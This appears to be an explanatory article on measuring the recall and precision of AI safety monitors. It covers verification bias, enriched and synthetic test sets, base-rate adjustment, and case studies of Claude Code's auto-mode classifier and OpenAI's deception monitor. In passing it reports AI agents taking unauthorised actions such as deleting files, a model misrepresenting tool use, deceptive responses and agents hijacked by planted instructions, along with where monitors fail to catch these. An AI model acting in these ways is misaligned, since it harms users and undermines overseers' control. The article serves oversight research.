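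Flagged-only labels are still useful for comparing thresholds. If the team raises the threshold to just above the band, the monitor loses 250 of its 1,200 catches and 750 of its 1,200 false flags. The team can tell that recall will fall by about a fifth and precision will rise to 68%, even without knowing that recall was originally 60%. It can't make the same calculation for a lower threshold, because nobody has labelled the cases that would become flags.

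The same kind of selection can distort a check on human labellers. For each category, Markov and colleagues audited their labellers using ten samples the labellers had marked as undesired and another ten to which the classifier gave a probability above 50%. The second group was meant to estimate the labellers' recall. But neither group could include undesired content that both the labellers and the classifier had missed. The classifier had learned from such labellers' verdicts, so it may well have missed the same kinds of content as they did.

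### Recall measured against user or employee reports

User reports can give a much better estimate of recall if the evaluator treats them as a separate test set, including reports of cases the monitor had already flagged, instead of adding only the reported misses to the monitor's catches. In the example, users reported 50 of the 800 positives that the monitor missed, or 6.25%. If they are equally likely to report the positives it caught, they will also report 75 of those. The monitor then flagged 75 of the 125 reported positives, which gives the correct recall of 60%.

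This works only if people report flagged and unflagged positives at the same rate, which is unlikely. People mostly report what is obvious, and obvious cases are also easier for the monitor to catch. In the earlier version of the example, the monitor caught 900 of 1,000 blatant positives and 300 of 1,000 subtle ones. If users report 10% of the blatant cases and 1% of the subtle ones, they report 110 positives, of which the monitor flagged 93, so measured recall is 85%.

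Measured recall also depends on what the monitor does when it flags something. If it stops an agent before any harm is done, the user has nothing to report, so the reports will consist mainly of misses and measured recall will be too low. If it instead shows a warning, people may report cases they would otherwise have ignored, which would make measured recall too high.

A company whose staff use its coding agents can make the same comparison with employees' reports. Employees know what they asked for and often inspect the result, so they are more likely than most users to notice that an agent has deleted the wrong files or ignored a restriction. If the monitor had flagged nearly all the incidents they reported, it probably misses few incidents of the kind that employees notice and report.

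Employee reports are little help in detecting an agent that quietly weakens a test and then announces that the code passes, because the employee may never find out. They are even less help with misuse, since people trying to misuse a model have no reason to report themselves.

Having few reports also leaves the monitor's recall uncertain. If employees report ten incidents and the monitor had flagged all ten, its recall on reportable incidents could still be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it had flagged 20 out of 20, its recall could still be as low as 86%.

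In the example, users reported 75 of the monitor's 1,200 catches, so a company could also make the reverse comparison and truthfully announce that its monitor had found 1,125 problems that nobody reported. This would be a good argument for running the monitor, but the figure measures how much people missed, and the monitor's recall could still be almost anything.

### Verification bias in medicine

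Doctors have the same difficulty when the definitive test for a disease is expensive or invasive, because they mostly give it to patients whose first test was positive. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that if only patients with positive results get the definitive test, a study usually overstates sensitivity (recall), because it finds too few false negatives, and understates specificity, because it finds too few true negatives.

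One of their examples is SPECT, a heart scan used to detect coronary artery disease. The definitive test is angiography, an examination of the arteries themselves, and the scan result can influence whether a patient gets angiography. In a 2002 study by Miller and colleagues, SPECT had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 13% before adjustment. After the Begg–Greenes correction, which estimates how many of the patients who did not get angiography have the disease, sensitivity was 65% and specificity was 67%.

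Choosing a test set by the monitor's own scores usually doesn't distort precision. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of screening for rheumatic heart disease, adjusting for verification bias lowered sensitivity from 78.8% to 55.6% and raised specificity from 89.5% to 96.5%, but the positive predictive value (precision) stayed at 23.7%.

The bias has often gone unnoticed. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. A measure that combines sensitivity and specificity can hide the bias, because the errors in the two go in opposite directions. Pavlou and colleagues suggest this is one reason two large reviews found almost no effect of partial verification on one such measure, the diagnostic odds ratio.

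When the behaviour is rare, an evaluator can easily correct the error in an AI monitor's specificity, but not the error in its recall. On flagged cases alone, the false-positive rate is 100%, since every benign case in the set is a false flag. But the evaluator knows the total number of conversations and that nearly all were benign. Dividing the 1,200 false flags by roughly a million gives a false-positive rate of 0.12%, which would hardly change if the monitor had missed 10,000 positives instead of 800.

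Reviewing a few unflagged cases does not remove the bias if the evaluator then pools all the labels without weighting them. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an algorithm that searches health records for patients with a given disease, much as a monitor searches conversations. The algorithm marks 100 of 1,100 patients as having the disease, and reviewers check the records of 50 marked and 50 unmarked patients. They confirm 49 of the marked cases and find three cases among the unmarked patients, so the apparent sensitivity is 49 ÷ 52 = 94.2%. But three missed cases in 50 records imply about 60 among all 1,000 unmarked patients, and the true sensitivity is about 62%.

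Bhasin and colleagues confirmed in simulations that this error grows as the disease becomes rarer. In the million-conversation example, reviewers who labelled 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations would find 500 positives among the flagged and, on average, 0.8 among the unflagged. Pooling the labels gives a recall of 99.8%.

A subtler version arises when reviewers label the flagged cases with a good method and the rest with a weaker one. For example, experts might read the flagged cases while a cheap model labels the others. If the model finds only 200 of the 800 positives that the monitor missed, measured recall is 1,200 ÷ 1,400 = 86%. Pavlou and colleagues call this differential verification and expect it to inflate both sensitivity and specificity. In the two reviews they cite, the diagnostic odds ratio was 1.6 and 2.2 times as high in studies with this flaw as in studies without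 it, although the first estimate was compatible with no effect.

Reviewers may also judge a case differently because they know the monitor flagged it. Pavlou and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where doctors who know the first test was positive search the definitive test more carefully for signs of disease. With an AI monitor, this could raise measured precision, particularly if the reviewer reads the monitor's explanation first. Hiding the flags and mixing in some unflagged cases would prevent it.

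### Comparing a monitor with a rival

Labels collected from one monitor's flags give that monitor an unfair advantage over any other monitor tested on them. Suppose a company is thinking of replacing monitor A with monitor B. Each catches 1,200 of the 2,000 positives, and 600 of these are caught by both. The company has labelled only A's flags, so it knows of 1,200 positives. On these, A's recall is 100% and B's is 50%, although both have a true recall of 60%.

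B's measured precision may also be too low. If B also raises 2,400 flags and the company treats every unlabelled case as benign, only 600 of B's flags count as correct, so its measured precision is 25% instead of 50%. The company might conclude that B is worse in every respect, even though the two monitors are equally good and B would find 600 positives that A misses.

Labels from active learning can also favour the classifier that selected them. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) examines whether a sample chosen for one classifier is useful for training another, and describes such samples as biased in favour of a particular classifier. It points out that in language processing people often collect and label data before they choose a model. When a company upgrades the model behind its monitor, its old labels still cover the examples that the previous version scored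 as uncertain.

Researchers who evaluate search engines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. To measure how well an engine finds relevant documents, they need to know which documents are relevant to each query, but there are too many documents to read them all. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of an evaluation of search engines for COVID-19 research, notes that relevant documents are usually so rare that a random sample small enough to label would be expected to contain none.

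The usual solution is pooling, which the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) introduced. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) describes the pool for each query as the documents that any participating engine ranked near the top. People judge only the documents in the pool.

Pooling treats the participating engines fairly, but it can underrate a new system that retrieves relevant documents outside the pool. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (2016) calls this a well-known problem with reusing old judgments. Scoring methods typically treat unjudged documents as irrelevant, so the new system gets no credit for relevant documents that earlier systems missed.

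*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured the size of this effect on four collections. For each of six families of search models, it removed the documents that only that family had contributed to the pool and treated them as irrelevant, as if the family had arrived after the judging ended. It then checked whether any two models changed places in the ranking.

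Ten such swaps occurred on a collection about COVID-19, eight on one about finance, one on another financial collection and none on the fourth, where the families' results overlapped more. The largest loss for any model was 0.055 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Judging the new documents whenever a new model joined removed all 19 swaps.

The same remedy works for monitors. If the company also labels B's flags, it finds the other 600 positives that B caught, for a total of 1,800. Each monitor now has a measured recall of 1,200 ÷ 1,800 = 67%, so the comparison is fair. When the monitors' flags overlap heavily, there is little extra to label, and skipping it causes little error.

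The 67% is still too high, because 200 positives were missed by both monitors. Adding more monitors to the pool will catch some of these, but similar monitors may all miss the same ones.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) deals with this difficulty in a prostate cancer study that used three screening tests. Participants were advised to have a biopsy if any test was positive. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted a lesion on his scan. Correcting for verification bias significantly raised the specificity estimates for every test but left the sensitivity estimates about the same. With only one biopsy among those 221 men, the study contains almost no information about cancers that all three tests missed.

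## Test sets of adversarial, synthetic and deliberately hard cases

Many evaluators test a monitor on cases that someone invented or collected for their difficulty, rather than on cases picked from real traffic by keyword searches or score cut-offs. A red team, people or models trying to defeat the monitor, writes attacks. Language models generate hundreds of positives, and researchers gather harmless requests that look harmful to see whether the monitor flags them.

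Such sets are good at finding failures. OpenAI explains in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of a million, so developers still need red-teaming and targeted tests. A red team can write dozens of attacks of a kind that almost never occurs, and each one the monitor misses shows the developer a weakness to fix.

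The share of invented attacks that a monitor misses is not its miss rate on ordinary traffic, because nobody knows how many real conversations each attack represents.

In one version of the million-conversation example, the monitor catches 900 of 1,000 blatant positives and 300 of 1,000 subtle ones, so its true recall is 60%. Measured recall would be 30% if a red team wrote only subtle cases for the test set, and 90% if a language model generated only blatant ones. If the red team submits only attacks that the monitor missed, measured recall will be 0%, and it may rise to 100% once the developer has fixed those particular failures. True recall will still be 60% unless the fixes also help the monitor catch positives in real traffic.

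Hard cases usually make a monitor look worse than it is on ordinary traffic, but it could do even worse against a real attacker. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* argues that benchmark results probably overestimate real safety, because a real adversary can always be more creative than the people who built the benchmark. A red team's attacks may be more skilful than most misuse in a given month but less skilful than those of one determined attacker.

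The same benchmark reports recall at a threshold that flags fewer than 10% of benign traces. It avoids the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because F1, like precision, depends on the share of positives. The recall figure still depends on which positives the benchmark contains.

### Synthetic positives that are too easy

Positives written by a language model tend to resemble each other, which makes them easier to detect. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect for detectors of prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in text that an AI model will read. Real examples of two kinds of injection were scarce, so they used a model to paraphrase the ones they had. These template-derived examples made up 39% of the injections in their test set.

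Shire and Kim's best detector had an F1 of 0.997 on the template-derived examples and 0.983 on the rest. Because the shortfall from a perfect score was much larger on the rest (0.017, compared with 0.003), they treat the second figure as their main result. Even that figure may be too high, since a model had also rewritten all the benign prompts they took from public collections.

A monitor may also detect that a case is artificial. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of a model's work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions.

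When an evaluator combines synthetic positives with benign cases from real traffic, a monitor could score well by flagging whatever looks like a test. Producing both classes in the same way prevents this. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, one model completed both the harmful and the benign traces, and some benign traces share their opening with a harmful trace but end in a refusal. Artificial style then does little to distinguish the classes, although recall may still depend on how that model writes.

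### Hard benign cases

Deliberately difficult benign cases raise the measured false-positive rate. Shire and Kim assembled 1,472 harmless prompts that a detector might misclassify as injections, such as security documentation and discussions of how system prompts work. They took 872 of these from three public collections by filtering for topics such as security and prompt design. They wrote the other 600 for the set, using a lot of language typical of injections.

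The best detector tested flagged 1.2% of the ordinary benign prompts in the test set, 31% of the hard prompts from public collections and 48% of the composed hard prompts. Wrong labels do not explain these differences, because a second annotator, who had not seen the first annotator's labels, agreed on whether a prompt was benign in 199 of 200 cases.

Which prompts are hard depends partly on the detector. A simpler detector based on word frequencies did worse on the public prompts (46%) than on the composed ones (33%). A list of keywords and regexes caught only 3.5% of the injections in the ordinary test set and raised no false alarms there, but it flagged 23% of the hard benign prompts.

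Labelling cases near the threshold would have missed most of these errors. In one training run of the best detector, 32% of the hard benign prompts scored 0.9 or higher and 63% scored 0.1 or lower, so few fell in between.

Shire and Kim state that false positive rates on hard prompts do not predict the rates in deployment, which depend on how common such prompts are in the application. If 1% of benign traffic resembled the hard prompts from public collections and the rest resembled the ordinary test set, the best detector would flag about 1.5% of it. If 10% resembled the hard prompts, the detector would flag 4.3%.

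An evaluator who ignores this can be wrong by a large factor. In the million-conversation example, the monitor flags 4% of the benign conversations that contain a search term. If that rate applied to all 998,000 benign conversations, the monitor would raise about 39,900 false flags a month, but it actually raises 1,200. A threshold chosen on curated benign data is unreliable for the same reason.

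Training on hard cases can also make a problem look solved when it is not. When Shire and Kim added hard benign examples to the training data, false flags almost disappeared on the composed prompts but largely remained on the public ones. A developer who had written both the training examples and the test prompts would have seen only the improvement on the composed prompts.

### One scorer, two audits

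Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, directly compares a hard test set with a more even one. The study concerns an automatic scorer that checks whether a model has made unsupported claims about something that does not exist. Six models answered 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists, under six kinds of prompt that differed in how hard they pressed the model to answer. The scorer applied fixed rules and sent ambiguous responses to a language model to judge.

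Crayton checked the scorer on two samples. The stress audit deliberately included extra responses to the high-pressure prompts and extra responses that the rules had marked as ambiguous. The balanced audit took 48 responses to each kind of prompt, eight from each model.

| | Stress audit | Balanced audit |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 550 | 288 |
| True positives | 111 | 120 |
| False positives | 52 | 18 |
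| False negatives | 58 | 4 |
| True negatives | 329 | 146 |
| Precision | 68.1% | 87.0% |
| Recall | 65.7% | 96.8% |
| False-positive rate | 13.6% | 11.0% |

The same scorer missed 34% of positives in the stress audit and 3% in the balanced audit, but its false-positive rate hardly differed. The stress audit evidently contained much harder positives but only slightly harder benign cases.

Part of the gap in precision comes from the share of positives, which was 31% in the stress audit and 43% in the balanced one. At the balanced audit's error rates, precision on a set with 31% positives would be about 80%. So roughly 7 of the 19 points come from the lower share of positives and the other 12 from harder cases.

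The balanced audit's figures may differ from the scorer's accuracy on real traffic, because the audit gives equal weight to six models and six kinds of prompt, and real traffic does not. The false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one kind of prompt to 33.3% for another, so a different mix could change the overall rate, though the counts are small enough that the variation may be due to chance.

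The reference labels in both audits also came from a language model, Mistral Large 3. A second model agreed with it on 94 of the 96 responses in the balanced audit that both models labelled. However, two models can make the same mistakes, and Crayton collected no human labels. Crayton tried to adjust one comparison between prompts to account for the scorer's errors, but the result was too uncertain to use.

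The stress audit was built to find failures, so Crayton did not reweight it to estimate ordinary accuracy. But the 58 misses it found are more useful for improving the scorer than the four in the balanced audit.

### Difficult prompts as forecasts

Even if a hard test set gives the wrong rate, it might still show whether a new version is better or worse than the old one. Williams and colleagues tested this for model misbehaviour. They compared forecasts based on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the production prompts that had earlier led models to misbehave, with forecasts from a method they call deployment simulation.

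To simulate a deployment, researchers randomly sampled users' messages from ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They cut off each conversation after the sampled message and had the new model write the next response. Automated graders then counted how often the responses showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same graders on its real traffic. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production measurements, and studied earlier releases retrospectively.

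Challenging Prompts cover only disallowed content, such as violent or sexual material. In 13 comparisons of such content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%), hardly better than chance. With only 13 comparisons, the size of the gap between the two methods is uncertain.

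One likely reason for the poor forecasts is that earlier models had already failed on these prompts. A new model may do better on them without being safer overall, because it fails on different prompts.

Williams and colleagues measured the behaviour of models, not the accuracy of monitors, so their results apply to monitors only by analogy. But the same thing could happen with monitors. Take monitors A and B from the earlier comparison, which each catch 1,200 of 2,000 positives, 600 of them in common. If the company builds a test set from the 800 positives that A missed, A's recall on it is 0%, while B catches 600 of them, a recall of 75%. B looks much better than A, although both have a true recall of 60%.

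Forecasts could still be wrong when the prompts were representative. In "calculator hacking", a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, not to the choice of conversations.

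That was the worst of the GPT-5.4 forecasts. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly where rates changed substantially. OpenAI also does not expect the method, at the scale it used, to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so red teams are still needed to find the rarest failures.

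### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran commands or changed files. In auto mode, a language model acting as a classifier makes these decisions instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised. A fast first stage screens each action, and a slower second stage reasons about those that the first stage flagged.

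Claude Code allows the agent to read files and to edit files inside the project directory without a check by the classifier, since users can review such edits through version control.

Published miss rates for Claude Code range from 5.7% to 81%, where a miss is a dangerous or unauthorised action that it allows. Anthropic published the first rates in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and more in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Tests by outside researchers include *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

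| Test cases | Who chose them | Version tested | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions | Anthropic, from its employees' sessions | Classifier on Sonnet 4.6 | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Anthropic | Classifier on Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% |
| 142 unauthorised actions on ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues wrote the tasks | Agent on Sonnet 4.6 | 81% |
| 1,053 planted commands | Anthropic, for a user study | Not stated | 11% |
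| Synthetic attacks | Apollo Research | Before and after changes to the classifier | 12%, then 7% |
| 24 unauthorised actions on the same ambiguous tasks | Yang and colleagues reused the tasks | Claude Code 2.1.311, classifier on Sonnet 5 | 54% |

#### Anthropic's first figures

The 52 real actions come from sessions in which an employee refused to approve the action or in which it was flagged afterwards. Anthropic calls the resulting 17% "the honest number", and it is the only miss rate in the table measured on dangerous actions that arose in ordinary work. But 17% of 52 is about nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. (The first stage alone missed 6.6%, which is not a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. That would not reduce the uncertainty from having only 52 cases.)

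The way Anthropic found these actions probably makes the classifier look more accurate than it is, because the set, like the employee reports discussed earlier, leaves out actions nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same 52 cases during development, to tune the first stage's recall and to compare designs when deciding how much of the transcript the classifier should read. A fresh set of 52 might well give a higher miss rate.

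On the 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the miss rate was 5.7%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. This figure is far more precise than the 17%, but it describes cases generated for the test. The synthetic set also contains only attempts to send data outside, while the set behind the 17% contains many kinds of overstepping, so these figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the cases being synthetic.

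A third dataset contained 10,000 ordinary tool calls from Anthropic employees, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Ji and colleagues describe both this figure and the 17% as rates on production traffic, but the 17% came from the curated set of 52.

#### Ambiguous tasks

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs or restarting services. They varied how precisely the user specified what to change, and placed things the user was entitled to change next to similar things that were off limits. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, 142 of them unauthorised. Claude Code allowed 115 of the 142 (81%, confidence interval 74% to 87%).

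The 81% miss rate combines two kinds of failure. Of the 142 unauthorised actions, 51 were file edits that bypass the classifier, so they count as misses automatically. The classifier evaluated the other 91 and allowed 64, so its own miss rate was 70%. The combined rate reflects how much protection a user would get on these tasks.

File edits made up 93 of the 253 actions here, partly because the agent edited files when a command it expected was missing from the test environment. They may be more or less important in real use. Deleting stored files, one of the four kinds of task, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, the overall miss rate would be 64%.

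Claude Opus judged whether each action was authorised, using fixed rules that Ji and colleagues wrote for each task. A human checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues correctly say that their figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17% because the workloads are so different, but they misdescribe the 17%.

Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on a later version of Claude Code, with Sonnet 5.5 as the agent and Sonnet 5 as the classifier. The classifier approved 13 of the 24 unauthorised actions submitted to it, or 54%. This count excludes actions never submitted to the classifier, so the comparable figure from Ji and colleagues is 70%, not 81%. With only 24 cases, the confidence interval around the 54% runs from about 35% to 72%, so the true rates in the two studies may be the same.

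The classifier's decisions also varied between runs. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions, it missed 10 (42%) in one run and 16 (67%) in another.

The new agent's behaviour determined which positives the classifier faced. In this study, 24 unauthorised actions reached the classifier and 13 got through, compared with 91 and 64 in the earlier one. If a better agent stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to catch, and the classifier's miss rate can rise even while fewer unauthorised actions get through.

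The labels are a bigger problem. Yang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and found 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, of which 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tool outputs. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of support tickets, but under the benchmark's answer the agent may delete only that user's files.

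Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's classifier missed 8% of the unauthorised actions, and it blocked 2% of the authorised ones instead of 42%. Much of the 54%, and probably of the earlier 81%, therefore reflects rules that the classifier had not been given. One could still defend the original labels, since a careful colleague would ask before deleting somebody else's files, but the classifier did not ignore clear instructions in most of these cases.

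Changing the model behind the classifier can also produce a misleading miss rate. With Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Sonnet 5, misses fell to 1 in 24 because Opus 5.5 refused every request to carry out the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The same change raised wrongful blocks from 23 to 134 on 224 authorised actions from another benchmark.

Some published results for "auto mode" come from a configuration that Anthropic does not ship. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares several approval systems for coding agents, ran Claude Code 2.1.288 with its built-in rules but used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier model and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. These results are evidence about Anthropic's rules and prompts, but only indirect evidence about the product its customers use.

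#### Planted commands and synthetic attacks

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of these requests (13.6%). The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands and missed 116 (11%).

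The comparison between people and classifier is fairly strong because both judged the same commands, though the testers had no projects of their own at stake and may have been less careful than real users. The 11% is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands. In most of the misses it examined in its first evaluation, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. Anthropic also does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few dozen, the 1,053 trials would be much less informative than trials of 1,053 different commands.

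Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some successful attacks and advice on strengthening the classifier, then tested the improved version on a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 7% miss rate is harder to interpret because it pools the two sets, and Anthropic had strengthened the classifier against attacks from the shared set. On the held-out set, the new classifier caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the miss rate on that set had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 7.8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks of the kind Apollo writes. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because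 the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

The company Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode. None of the 2,160 attempts succeeded. But Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% even without auto mode or any other added safeguard. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. These attacks left auto mode almost nothing to stop, so the perfect score shows that the whole system resisted them but provides very little evidence about the classifier's recall.

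#### A comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions with and without auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

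Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all of them. If it flagged 1,000 manually approved sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes.

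Anthropic may still be right that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions, and the user study gives some reason to expect it. To support this with real sessions, Anthropic would need to know the share of sessions in each mode that were harmful, counting harm the pipeline did not flag. It would also have to adjust for differences in users and tasks between the two groups, because people who choose auto mode may give Claude different work.

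## Recomputing precision for the real base rate

An evaluator who has tested a monitor on an enriched set can estimate its precision on real traffic without labelling a new sample. The calculation uses the monitor's recall, its false-positive rate and the base rate in the traffic. It corrects for too many positives in the test set, but not for positives or benign cases that differ in kind from those in real traffic.

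### The formula

Let R be the recall, F the false-positive rate and π the base rate. Out of N cases, Nπ are positives, and the monitor flags RNπ of them. The other N(1 − π) cases are benign, and the monitor flags FN(1 − π) of those. Dividing the flagged positives by all flagged cases, N cancels out:

precision = Rπ ÷ (Rπ + F(1 − π))

For a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, precision depends on the base rate as follows:

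| Base rate | True flags per 100,000 cases | False flags per 100,000 cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

As the base rate falls below 10%, the number of false flags hardly changes, but the number of true flags keeps shrinking. When positives are rare, about half the flags are correct if the false-positive rate equals the recall multiplied by the base rate, and most are wrong if the false-positive rate is higher. Williams and colleagues measured self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns. At that rate, a monitor with 90% recall would need a false-positive rate below about one in 30,000 for most of its flags to be correct.

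Evaluators often don't know the base rate, and they need a random sample of the traffic to estimate it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of base rates, so that readers can pick the rate that fits their case.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell from the harmless-looking first steps of a plan that the plan will end in an unethical act. The benchmark pairs each unethical plan with an ethical one, but the paper calculates precision for a single stated base rate of 8%. Precision ranges from 34.9% for Gemma3-27B, which misses 13.9% of the unethical plans, to 100% for GPT-5.4, which misses 30.8%.

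The 8% is roughly the share of malicious queries in real chatbot use, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. It is probably far too high for most of the behaviours that monitors look for. Gemma3-27B's figures imply a false-positive rate of roughly 14%, so at a base rate of 0.2% its precision would be about 1%.

GPT-5.4's 100% precision means that it flagged no ethical plans in the test, but it could still flag some in a larger sample. Even if it had judged 1,000 ethical plans and flagged none, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, its precision would be 95% at a base rate of 8%, but only 32% at a base rate of 0.2%. The rarer the behaviour, the more benign cases an evaluator needs to measure the false-positive rate precisely enough.

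### A test of the formula

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the formula on financial data, where they could check every flag against official records. Their detector scans the prices of stock-index futures for sudden moves that might mark an economic announcement. They ran it on three sets of dates.

Precision was 100% on the US Federal Reserve's meeting dates, all of which had an announcement, and 91% on first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had one. On a broader set of business days, only 10.5% of which had an announcement, precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula gives. Someone who treated precision as a fixed property of the detector would have expected about 95.5%.

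This was easier than an evaluator's usual task, because Huang and colleagues took the recall from the same business days and derived the false-positive rate from the detector's rule. However, the recall and false-positive rate measured on the first Fridays alone would have given a precision of about 21%, which is still close. The Federal Reserve's dates would have been no use, because they include no benign dates on which to measure false positives.

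### When the adjustment gives the wrong answer

The formula works only if the share of positives is the sole difference between the test set and real traffic. The test positives must be as easy to catch as real ones, and the benign test cases must be as likely to trigger a false flag as benign cases in real traffic.

The set of 800 keyword positives and 800 random benign conversations fails this condition. On that set, the example monitor has a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 0.12% and a precision of 99.9%. Adjusting for the base rate of 0.2% lowers the precision estimate to 60%, but the true precision is 50%. The remaining error comes from using the 90% recall measured on keyword positives instead of the true recall of 60%.

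Unrepresentative benign cases can distort the estimate more. If the evaluator instead labels all 20,800 keyword matches, the measured false-positive rate is 4% and the measured precision is 47%. Adjusting for the base rate lowers the precision to 4.3%. The adjustment corrects for the excess of positives but not for the suspicious-looking benign cases that had been offsetting it, so it makes the estimate much less accurate.

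Errors in the false-positive rate (F) usually matter more than errors in recall (R). The ratio of true to false flags is proportional to R ÷ F. If true recall is 60%, a test can overstate it by at most a factor of 1.67, but it can easily overstate or understate a small false-positive rate by a factor of ten or more.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured how much the choice of benign cases matters when testing detectors that read an agent's tool calls for signs that planted instructions have taken control of it. On one test set, where about half the cases were attacks, a simple detector caught 77.1% of the attacks and flagged 19.2% of the benign cases, which implies a precision of about 80% on that set. If 2% of sessions were attacks, the same detector's precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every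 true one.

However, 27% of the cases without an attack were "hard negatives". The detector flagged 38.7% of these, compared with 11.8% of the ordinary benign cases. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all benign traffic were ordinary and 3.9% if it were all hard. Precision could therefore vary by a factor of three even if the base rate were known exactly.

Published evaluations rarely report what a reader needs to make this adjustment. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. In test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

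### OpenAI's deception monitor

For a monitor already in use, the evaluator also knows what share of the traffic it flags. Multiplying that share by precision gives the share of traffic that is both positive and flagged, and dividing by recall adds the positives that the monitor missed:

base rate = share flagged × precision ÷ recall

OpenAI's deception monitor had 81% precision and 84% recall on an internal dataset, and it flagged about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses in representative conversations. If precision and recall are the same in those conversations, the true rate of deception is 2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84, or about 2.0%. If precision there is 40% and recall is still 84%, the true rate is about 1.0%.

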